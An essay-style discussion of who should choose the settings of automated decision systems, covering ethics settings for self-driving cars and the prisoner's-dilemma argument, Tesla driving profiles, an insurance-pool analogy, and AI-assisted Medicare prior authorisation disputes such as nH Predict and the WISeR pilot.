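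Crashes this stark would be rare. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) points out that with millions of cars on the road even unlikely events will happen, and that programmers need a rule for them in any case. Milder versions are common, for example when a car moves away from a lorry and closer to a cyclist.

### Personal, mandatory and no ethics settings

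An *ethics setting* determines how a car distributes harm that it can't avoid. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, compares three arrangements:

- With a *personal ethics setting*, the passengers choose.
- With a *mandatory ethics setting*, the state chooses one setting and enforces it for every car.
- With *no ethics setting*, cars have no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another.

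Bracanović assumes that personal settings would mostly be selfish and that a mandatory one would be impartial, for instance by always saving the greatest number. Neither is true by definition, since a passenger could choose to put pedestrians first and a government could order cars to protect their passengers. But it is reasonable to guess that many passengers would be selfish. In a poll Bracanović cites, 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

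The argument for personal settings resembles the one for personalised models. People disagree about the ethics of such crashes, and it is unclear why a car maker or a government should decide for them. The philosopher Jason Millar argued along these lines that designers should leave the choice to users where they reasonably can.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller reply that personal settings would make everyone less safe, including the people who chose them. They compare this to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

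Suppose Johanna and Karl each own a self-driving car, and the two cars may one day collide. Each owner can choose an impartial setting or a self-protecting one. The illustrative numbers below show how bad the risk is for each of them, with Johanna's first.

| | Karl chooses impartial | Karl chooses self-protecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna chooses impartial** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Johanna chooses self-protecting** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

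If Karl's car is impartial, Johanna gets 0 if hers protects her and −1 if hers is impartial. If his car protects him, she gets −2 if hers protects her and −3 if hers is impartial. She is better off with the self-protecting setting either way, and so is Karl. They both choose it and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cars were impartial.

The same result follows from counting deaths. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on Gogoll and Müller's paper, summarises their example in which one car carries two people and another carries one. Under an impartial rule, the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own occupants and either is equally likely to control the outcome, one or two people die with equal probability, an average of 1.5 deaths. Nobody knows in advance which seat they will be in, so each person's chance of dying is 1/3 under the impartial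 rule and 1/2 under selfish settings.

Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning drivers to switch to a selfish setting eventually, once they notice that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them. Johanna can't solve the problem by choosing well, because her choice does not bind Karl. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to require a setting that minimises harm to everyone affected. They also mention that if cars count lives, a passenger could become safer by paying somebody to ride along, a strange side effect that they think is unlikely to matter much.

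The argument depends on people being exposed to each other's settings in roughly the same way. This is plausible for Johanna and Karl, but not for someone who walks everywhere, because she has no setting and gains nothing from a selfish one. She objects that other people have put her at risk for their own benefit. That objection also counts against selfish settings, and more directly, because it does not depend on showing that selfish drivers end up worse off.

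The payoffs also assume that Johanna cares only about her own safety. If the thought of her car killing Karl to save her lowered her payoff by more than 1, she would keep the impartial setting whatever he did. Experiments would be needed to find out how many people are like this.

### What people choose for themselves and for others

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of Americans in 2015. In the first, with 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 participants, an average of 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian.

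Participants were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a setting for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy. People who want everyone else's car to be impartial but their own to protect them are in the position that Gogoll and Müller describe.

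A mandatory setting would solve the problem only if people accepted it, and many participants did not. In the sixth survey, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a rule might cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would stay in more dangerous cars.

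This could easily happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, and that if everyone switched to self-driving cars there would be 20 deaths with selfish settings or 19 with impartial ones. Mandating impartial settings would then save one life a year. But every 1% of drivers who kept their old cars because of the mandate would add about 0.8 deaths, so the benefit would disappear once slightly more than 1% refused to switch.

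The surveys are weak evidence of what drivers would do. Participants earned 25 cents each for answering questions about cars that almost none of them had used, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that attitudes at the start of a debate may not last. It is also easier to express a preference for a self-protecting car in a questionnaire that describes the crash in detail than in a showroom, where buyers also consider price and comfort.

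De Melo, Marsella and Gratch's *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019) studied choices instead of opinions. It compared how people program a self-driving car with how they act when driving themselves, using computerised dilemmas in which individual and collective interests conflict. There were 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). People cooperated more when programming the car than when driving. De Melo and colleagues' explanation is that selfish short-term rewards are less noticeable when people write a rule in advance. Gratch said in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected machines to make people more selfish.

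*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants also wrongly believed that the agents would contribute less than people. A belief like this could lead a driver to choose a selfish setting in self-defence, even if they would happily choose an impartial one if other drivers did too.

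These experiments suggest that personal settings might be less selfish than the prisoner's dilemma predicts, especially if people choose them well before they need them. The results do not refute Gogoll and Müller, because nobody's life was at stake, and a person can program a car to be more cooperative than they are when driving but still favour themselves.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explore what would happen if the law let passengers choose. Their imaginary knob has three positions:

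| Position | Whose lives count for more | One passenger against several pedestrians | One passenger against one pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | The passengers' | Pedestrians die | Pedestrian dies |
| Impartial | Nobody's | Passenger dies | A preset rule or chance decides |
| Altruistic | Other people's | Passenger dies | Passenger dies |

The knob has no effect when the passenger is in no danger. In that case, a car that must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by should minimise deaths, whatever its owner prefers.

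The knob's main legal effect is to change who can claim a defence of *necessity*. Many legal systems recognise this defence for someone who harms another person to escape a serious danger that they did not cause and could not otherwise avoid. A human driver who keeps going to save his own life may be able to use it. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is not in danger, so the defence is doubtful. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would excuse a programmer for deciding that several pedestrians should die instead of one passenger. If the passenger sets the knob, the person making the choice is again the one in danger, and the defence may apply. It would protect the passenger from punishment, but the passenger might still have to pay damages.

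Contissa and colleagues consider letting passengers choose a self-driving car's ethical setting an advantage for manufacturers, which would otherwise be responsible for deciding who dies. The benefit to passengers is less obvious, since they would take on a responsibility that few of them have thought about. The comparison with a human driver is also imperfect, because the law can excuse someone who panics in half a second more easily than someone who chose the "egoistic" setting months earlier. Contissa and colleagues accept a version of this point, arguing that a choice made in advance removes the usual legal distinction between actively killing someone and letting a car continue on its course.

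Real crashes involve probabilities, so they also describe a knob with a continuous scale. The passenger gives a weight *x* to their own life and 1 − *x* to a stranger's. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability *p*, and going straight would kill the stranger with probability *q*, the car swerves when

*x* × *p* < (1 − *x*) × *q*.

Suppose *x* is 0.6, so the passenger values their own life at 1.5 times the stranger's. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 90%, swerving has an expected loss of 0.30 and going straight has one of 0.36, so the car swerves. If *q* is only 70%, the expected loss of going straight falls to 0.28, so the car goes straight and hits the stranger, although an impartial car would still have swerved. This is another form of the threshold rule in which the passenger chooses the ratio.

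Extreme ratios are hard to defend. If a passenger values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, the car would kill the stranger for certain to avoid a 2% chance of the passenger's death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the legal defence of necessity would cover this and want legislation or court decisions to limit how selfish a setting can be. They add, citing Patrick Lin, that a manufacturer should be liable if its knob allows an illegal choice. Lin was an early opponent of such knobs (Lin 2014, *Here's a Terrible Idea*).

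### Paying for a selfish setting

Contissa and colleagues also suggest that insurers should charge more, or provide less cover, when a passenger chooses an egoistic setting, because it makes injuries to other people more likely. In the table of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, switching from impartial to self-protecting always raises the driver's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other driver's by 2. A surcharge worth more than 1 would therefore make the impartial setting better for Johanna whatever Karl chose. A surcharge of 2 would make her pay for all the harm her choice causes him.

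Whether people can still choose a setting freely when it carries a surcharge depends partly on what the surcharge is for. If it equals the cost that Johanna's setting imposes on others, she loses nothing she was entitled to, because they didn't owe her a subsidy. She can still choose the egoistic setting if it matters enough to her, which a mandatory setting would not allow. A surcharge far above that cost would be closer to a ban that rich people could pay to avoid.

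Even a surcharge that accurately reflects the harm would affect richer and poorer drivers differently. A surgeon might barely notice an extra $500 a year, while a cleaner might have to accept the impartial setting. If both drive their children to school, the surgeon's car would put his child's safety ahead of a stranger's and the cleaner's would not, even if both parents had the same values. Insurers could adjust the surcharge for income, but it would then no longer match the harm, which does not depend on how much the driver earns.

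Pricing also doesn't obtain the stranger's consent. Insurance can compensate a dead pedestrian's family, but she never agreed to let a passenger buy priority over her. Pricing is much easier to justify when the harm is financial and compensation can make up for it. For risks to life, it seems acceptable only within a range the law already tolerates, which is roughly what Contissa and colleagues conclude. An insurer that sets the surcharge would also have considerable influence over which setting people choose, even though the passenger controls the knob.

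### Cars without an ethics setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish personal setting increases the total number of deaths and uses other people merely as means, which the philosopher Immanuel Kant thought nobody could justify. A mandatory setting would save more lives, but the state would be using the people it sacrificed merely as means, and it would take a life-or-death decision away from the individual.

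He adds that even utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, have reason to oppose a mandatory setting. He compares it with John Harris's *survival lottery*, a thought experiment in which a computer randomly picks a healthy person for doctors to kill so that the organs can save two or more patients. The lottery might improve everyone's chances of survival, but people would live in fear of being picked. Bracanović thinks a public rule that cars may sacrifice whoever is outnumbered would cause similar fear. Cars with no ethics setting would save fewer lives than cars with a mandatory one, but he thinks they would save more than cars with selfish settings and would not do comparable moral damage.

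The comparison with the lottery is strongest when a car kills a bystander on the pavement to save several people in the road. It is weaker for the passenger, because the passenger's car created the danger, whereas the healthy person in the lottery did nothing to make the patients ill. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, suggests that road users face similar risks and, before anyone knows who will be in the larger group, could all have reason to accept a rule that favours it. Bracanović could answer that the same is true of the lottery. His argument then depends on how frightened people would be, which he says he has not tried to establish. People already accept a risk of dying in traffic without much distress, so a rule that reduced the risk might not frighten them.

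A car without an ethics setting would still follow some rule in a crash. Suppose the rule is to brake as hard as possible and stay in lane. In the usual example, the car would kill the pedestrians and spare its passenger, just as it would under the egoistic setting. If there were a wall ahead and a pedestrian to one side, it would hit the wall and spare the pedestrian. The rule at least doesn't depend on who the people are or how many there are, which may be what Bracanović values in it. But an engineer would have chosen it, and it would determine who died, as any other default would.

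### Combining a mandatory default with personal choice

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings: Who Should Decide?*, defends a compromise in which the state mandates a default that passengers can change within limits. He draws on research into *choice architecture*, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Many people leave a default alone, so an impartial default could prevent much of the harm from selfish settings without forcing anyone to keep it. The prisoner's dilemma would remain among those who change it, so the limits matter as much as the default. Johannes Himmelreich, in *No wheel but a dial* (2022), also supports giving passengers some control, but finds the existing arguments for both personal and mandatory settings unsuccessful. He uses those arguments to work out what a good arrangement must achieve, then proposes a design for passenger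 settings.

German law has settled part of the question for self-driving cars. According to Kirchmair, the country's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 was the first comprehensive law on them. It requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that reduces harm, puts human life above other interests such as property, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age. A 2022 decree added that the car must protect people outside it at least as much as its occupants. The decree came after a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would put occupants first. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles similarly ban weighing personal characteristics and favouring occupants.

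The decree therefore appears to exclude the egoistic end of the knob, whether a passenger or a manufacturer wants it. Neither the act nor the decree specifies whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting five. Members of the government's ethics commission had disagreed about this in 2017. The commission opposed sacrificing some people to save others, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Kirchmair criticises the gap because it leaves the decision to manufacturers, and he leans towards protecting the larger group. The German approach shows that a state can forbid the most selfish settings without first agreeing on a complete theory of who should be saved.

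### Driving styles in cars on sale

Drivers can already choose settings that affect other people's safety, though these control driving style, not whom to sacrifice. The manual for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, lists five profiles. *Sloth* stays under the speed limit, *Chill* keeps to slower lanes, *Standard* follows the flow of traffic, *Hurry* goes faster and changes lanes more often, and *Mad Max* does both even more. Sloth is the default. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that a slow default reassures new users and may help with regulators.

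A driver who chooses Tesla's Mad Max mode arrives sooner, while people in other lanes share the extra risk. An earlier version offered Chill, Average and Assertive modes. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reported that Average and Assertive allowed illegal rolling stops, in which a car passes a stop sign without stopping completely. Under Tesla's manual, the driver is responsible throughout. The American road safety regulator took the same view when it contacted Tesla about Mad Max, according to Teslarati.

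The arrangement resembles Formosa's compromise of a cautious default and a limited range of alternatives, except that the company chose both and can change them. Drivers could once set exactly how far above the speed limit the car would go. Tesla removed this control in version 14, and in August 2026 its head of AI confirmed that it would not return (Internet Info Agency, *Tesla Confirms It Won't Restore FSD's Custom Max Speed Feature*, 2026). A Tesla owner writing for Electrek (2026) complained that none of the profiles matched the speed he wanted. He also pointed out that a car doing exactly 50 among traffic doing 60 suits nobody, so the best setting for one driver depends partly on what the others have chosen.

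His complaint is reasonable as far as his own comfort goes, but a driver has no general right to decide how far above the speed limit to drive on a shared road. There was no public decision about the range. Even if Tesla was right to narrow it, that gave the company no particular authority to choose those five profiles on behalf of everyone else on the road.

### An insurance pool

Health insurance can have the same structure, except that other people lose money rather than face physical danger. Suppose 1,000 people share their medical costs equally, and each can set the threshold for approving their own claims. One member could claim a treatment that costs 5,000 and is worth 1,000 to him. Each member, including him, pays 5. He gains 995, the other 999 members lose 4,995 between them, and the group is 4,000 worse off.

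Whatever the others do, claiming leaves him 995 better off. If all 1,000 members reason this way, each receives a treatment worth 1,000 and pays 5,000, so each loses 4,000. In general, if a treatment costs *c* and there are *n* members, a self-interested member claims whenever it is worth more than *c*/*n* to him, but the group benefits only when it is worth more than *c*. In this pool, the two cut-offs are 5 and 5,000. The gap grows with the size of the pool, because each claimant pays a smaller share of his own treatment.

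The members could use remedies similar to those for selfish cars. They could all agree to one approval threshold, which would work like a mandatory setting. They could also put a price on claims. A claimant who had to pay a fifth of the cost himself would pay 1,000 directly and 4 through the pool. This is slightly more than the treatment was worth to him, so he would not claim.

But the analogy fails in an important way, because a claimant may be in real need. If the stroke patient's rehabilitation costs 5,000 and would be worth 20,000 to him, paying for it is what the pool is for. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 members will need such treatment in a given year, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Each member pays 50 for a 1% chance of a benefit worth 20,000, which is worth 200 on average, plus the relief of being insured. A member who claims under those conditions is not taking advantage of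 anyone. Charging him a fifth of the cost might also stop him from getting the treatment because he does not have 1,000 to spend, even though he values it at far more.

Measuring values in money makes this problem worse. A poor patient might offer only 1,000 for a treatment that would let him walk again, while a rich one might offer 10,000 for a minor improvement. A threshold based on willingness to pay would approve the rich patient's claim and refuse the poor patient's. The members would need another measure of benefit, such as years of healthy life, and would have to agree on the most they would spend for each one.

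The harm is also distributed differently. A selfish car can impose an enormous loss on one stranger, whereas an unnecessary claim costs each of the other members 5. Wrongly refusing a claim can leave one patient unable to walk while saving each of the others only 5. People also don't normally claim just because they can. The treatment follows a stroke, involves six weeks of exhausting exercise that few enjoy, and usually requires a doctor's recommendation. The result in which all 1,000 members claim is therefore a warning about incentives rather than a prediction.

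A shared threshold still seems fairer than 1,000 personal ones, if it accounts for how much each patient would benefit. The members would do best to choose it before they know who will fall ill, when any of them could become the patient or one of those paying. De Melo and colleagues' results give some reason to expect people to choose more cooperatively at that stage. Applying the threshold is harder, because someone has to decide whether a treatment is worth 1,000 or 20,000 to a particular patient. Both that patient and an insurer that keeps whatever it does not spend have a stake in the answer.

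## When an insurer sets the model that decides coverage

In the United States, the stroke patient might need his insurer to approve his rehabilitation before it would pay, a step called *prior authorisation*. Much of the evidence about AI in these decisions comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and doctors directly and has rarely required prior authorisation. Under the private alternative, *Medicare Advantage*, the government pays insurers for each member, and nearly all plans require prior authorisation for some services. KFF, a health policy research group, counted nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions by these plans in 2024.

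### Settings along the path of a request

Suppose the patient has a Medicare Advantage plan and his doctor wants to send him to an inpatient rehabilitation facility. The request might go through the following stages, and someone can affect the outcome at each one.

| Stage | What someone can adjust | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Which diagnoses, test results and notes go into the file | The hospital and its doctors |
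| Rules on medical necessity | What counts as needing this level of care | Medicare, then the insurer that interprets its criteria |
| Score or draft | What the model predicts, and which past patients it learns from | The model's maker, often a contractor |
| Threshold | The score at which software approves a request or passes it to a reviewer | The insurer or its contractor |
| Human review | Time per case, performance targets, whether the reviewer sees the score | The reviewer's employer |
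| Approval or refusal | How many days of care to cover, and what reasons to give | The insurer |
| Appeal | Deadlines, new evidence, who reconsiders the case | Medicare's rules, and the insurer at first |

Patients control none of these settings, though they can decide whether to appeal. The settings for human review are easy to overlook because they are not part of the software. An insurer could keep the same threshold and still refuse more often by giving reviewers less time to look for reasons to disagree with the model.

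Some companies say their software can only approve requests, not refuse them. Cohere Health, which reviews requests for Medicare in Texas, makes this claim, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices. Even if so, the threshold for automatic approval would determine which patients get an immediate answer and which wait for a person who may refuse.

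### nH Predict and PxDx

The best-known dispute is about nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The estimate becomes a coverage threshold only if someone treats it as a limit. If the median stay for similar patients were 20 days, about half would have stayed longer, so an insurer that always stopped paying on day 20 would often stop too early.

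In November 2023, two families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. One was the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth's insurance business paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict tool to override doctors, knowing that few patients would appeal. A naviHealth spokesman told CBS News that the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need and did not make coverage decisions (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*).

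HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, though the target may have applied to averages over many patients. If the report is accurate, the target may have had more influence than the prediction itself, because it gave staff a reason to stick to the prediction.

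No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 the judge ruled that federal law overrode most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it built nH Predict and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. By autumn the case was moving towards a decision on whether the families could represent other members. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

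Cigna is defending a separate case over a system called PxDx. Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, according to a ProPublica count cited by CBS News. The plaintiffs allege that PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. At that speed, one doctor could refuse 300,000 claims in about 83 hours. A fast refusal may be correct if the claim plainly fails a clear rule, but then the decision came from the rule and the doctor's signature added very little.

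A Senate subcommittee investigating Medicare Advantage insurers reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the approval process. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show how much of the increase came from software rather than other policy changes.

### What refusal and appeal rates show

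The inspector general of the US health department has published better figures, though they cover all of an insurer's decisions, not only those that involved AI. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed against 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

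Out of every 1,000 requests, insurers therefore refused about 120, received 22 appeals and reversed 21 refusals. They reversed about 17% of all refusals, but nobody knows how many of the 98 refusals without an appeal were wrong. If patients with good cases are more likely to appeal, the share of refusals that deserved reversal is probably between 17% and 95%. A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, since the doctor may have sent new evidence. But HHS OIG concluded from the high reversal rate on appeal that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed.

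The "90% error rate" in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth has the same weakness. It is the share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth reversed, and the families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If that means 0.2% of patients who were refused coverage, UnitedHealth reversed fewer than two in every 1,000 refusals. Those reversals are enough to raise suspicion but far too few to measure how often nH Predict was wrong.

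NaviHealth processed half of the nursing facility requests that HHS OIG examined. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. These official findings do not separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth's other practices.

The stroke patient's request for inpatient rehabilitation would have been less likely to succeed. The 19 insurers refused 54% of these requests, and UnitedHealth refused 66%, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the insurers reversed 43% of the refusals on appeal, with individual insurers reversing between 14% and 86%. HHS OIG could not tell from these data how many refusals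 were inappropriate, and recommended that Medicare collect details of each request and investigate the variation. Medicare had not acted on either recommendation when HHS OIG last updated the page, and the next update is due in December 2026.

### Medicare's own pilot

In January 2026, traditional Medicare began a six-year experiment with AI, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, selected a different technology company for each state to review requests for a limited set of treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, a doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the case before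 Medicare pays. Software helps compare the file with Medicare's existing coverage rules, and only a licensed clinician may recommend refusing payment.

CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings from refused claims but has promised to penalise inappropriate decisions and high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). Records that EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) obtained by suing CMS show that the penalty for low accuracy and speed scores is only 5% to 10% of a company's payment. But a company earns nothing from a refusal that the patient overturns on appeal.

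Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 and the company's share of savings is 20%. The company earns nothing if it approves the treatment and $200 if it refuses and the refusal stands. If patients overturned 17% of refusals, as with the nursing facilities, the company would earn an average of $166 per refusal, or about $149 after a 10% penalty. The cost of reviews and the risk of losing the contract could offset some of this, but the payment formula itself always favours refusal. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

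Patients' chances also seem to have depended on where they lived. According to EFF, two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Differences between patients may explain some of the variation, but Innovaccer effectively set its approval threshold to zero for a reason unrelated to patients' needs. EFF is a party to the dispute and chose what to highlight, though the records come from CMS.

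Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the program launched. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to other states. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not need approval, so WISeR was probably responsible. The reductions may include treatments that were delayed or that doctors didn't bother to request, as well as refusals. One request in EFF's records had gone unanswered for 83 days, although CMS promised answers within 72 hours.

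Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Without that information, a saving isn't evidence that the companies chose good settings, because a much too strict threshold would save even more.

WISeR was still running in late 2026 despite several attempts to stop it. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it (Fu, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). In July, the Senate voted along party lines against ending it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). EFF's list of the records shows that CMS has asked four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct problems. A 2025 planning document describes a possible extension of WISeR to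 cancer treatment and MRI scans.

### Why an institution might be the right setter

Despite this record, institutions have good reasons to control coverage settings. An insurer spends money that belongs to a whole group, as in the invented pool of 1,000 members, so someone has to be able to refuse. For example, Medicare's average spending per service on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures quoted by Financial Express. These products accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent that year on the services WISeR targets. A patient who pays only a small part of the price has little reason to object.

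Doctors who charge for each treatment earn more by treating, so giving them the decision would not remove the conflict of interest. The insurer at least has a reason to ask whether the treatment is worth its cost. But the skin substitutes are a better argument for controlling spending than for screening patients. If the main problem is that their price rose ninefold, Medicare could pay less for them without judging anyone's medical needs.

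Institutions can also treat similar patients alike. If each doctor set the threshold, two stroke patients with the same 30% chance of success might get different answers because one had a doctor who was more generous or wrote better letters. An insurer can apply one threshold to all its members and test it on past claims. But patients with different insurers may still be treated differently. The 19 insurers' refusal rates for nursing facility requests ranged from 0.4% to 23%, and WISeR's companies also seem to have varied widely under the same federal coverage rules. Equal treatment is therefore a better argument for a detailed common rule than for letting each insurer or contractor choose its own.

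An insurer also has more evidence than any one doctor. The patient's doctor knows him better but can't have followed six million other patients. A large database could correct a doctor who is too hopeful or too pessimistic about rehabilitation. The insurer therefore has a good claim to help estimate the probability of success, but it has no special knowledge of how much the patient would value walking again, just as an oncologist has no special knowledge of how bad a month in pain would be.

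Finally, patients can sue an institution. The claims against UnitedHealth survived because they concern what the company promised its members about how it would decide coverage, and the court could then order it to disclose records about nH Predict. If thousands of doctors had each adjusted a private model, there would have been no common promise to enforce and no central records to examine. But lawsuits are slow. After about three years the families have no verdict, and Lokken died before the case began.

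### Objections to insurers as setters

The most obvious objection is that insurers save money by refusing coverage. In the nursing facility figures, for-profit insurers refused 13% of requests and nonprofit ones 8%, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. The difference is consistent with profit affecting decisions, though the two kinds of insurer may also have different members. KFF cites an average payment of $16,000 per nursing facility stay in traditional Medicare. At that price, an insurer that refused 100 stays and reversed 17 refusals on appeal would avoid about $1.3 million in payments, minus the cost of any care it covered instead.

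An insurer that corrects only the mistakes it notices will tend to become stricter over time, even if nobody there deliberately chooses a threshold that is unfair to patients. When the model wrongly approves a request, the insurer pays a bill that its own auditors may examine, but it may never find out about a wrongful refusal unless someone appeals.

Secrecy makes this tendency hard for outsiders to detect. EFF had to sue to get the WISeR records, and says little is known about the AI systems even now. The families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to learn how nH Predict worked. An insurer could reply that hospitals would tailor their requests to any criteria it published. That is a reasonable objection to revealing every detail of a model, but a poor reason to hide the medical standard a patient has to meet.

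Patients can already appeal when an insurer refuses coverage, but few do. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients appealed only about 12% of the refusals, though insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. LeadingAge reports that appeals over nursing facilities took six days on average, which patients would typically spend waiting in hospital. Someone recovering from a stroke may be in no condition to argue with an insurer. Even a successful appeal normally changes only one decision, so the model's threshold stays the same for the next patient.

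Insurers and CMS answer many of these objections by pointing to the clinicians who review refusals. But a clinician may simply follow the score, especially with a heavy workload or a target to meet. An insurer could test this by having some reviewers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output, then comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who did see it. If the score strongly affected the decisions, the people who chose the model and its threshold would be the real setters, even if a clinician signed each refusal.

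Human review may not reassure the public much either. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans to each judge one of four kinds of decision. The insurance scenario was about setting a high or low premium based on a customer's risk of heart disease, not about approving treatment. In that group, 49% found a human assessor acceptable and 48% an automated one, an insignificant difference statistically. People clearly preferred humans for decisions about hiring, mortgages and prison sentences. In hiring, 76% found a human acceptable and 44% a machine. One participant in the insurance group worried that employees under pressure to meet quotas might be inconsistent and unfair. People who distrust an insurer may have similar doubts about its staff and its software.

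Bosri and colleagues also made participants choose between desirable features of an automated system. In the insurance scenario, 78% preferred more accurate results to less bias. The choice was rather extreme, because the only unbiased system gave "highly incorrect" results and the example of bias was favouring brunettes. People might answer differently about a system that disadvantaged disabled patients. Smaller majorities put protection against tampering (55%) and privacy (54% or 56%, depending on the risk) ahead of fairness. In the hiring and prison scenarios, most people put fairness ahead of privacy, so an insurer could not assume that the public would accept the same trade-offs in insurance as elsewhere.

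### Models on both sides of a claim

Hospitals can build models too, including ones that predict what insurers will do. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Lang1, a family of language models trained on ordinary internet text and the records of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. They trained it further for five prediction tasks, including whether an insurer would refuse a claim, whether a patient would die in hospital, and whether a patient would return within 30 days.

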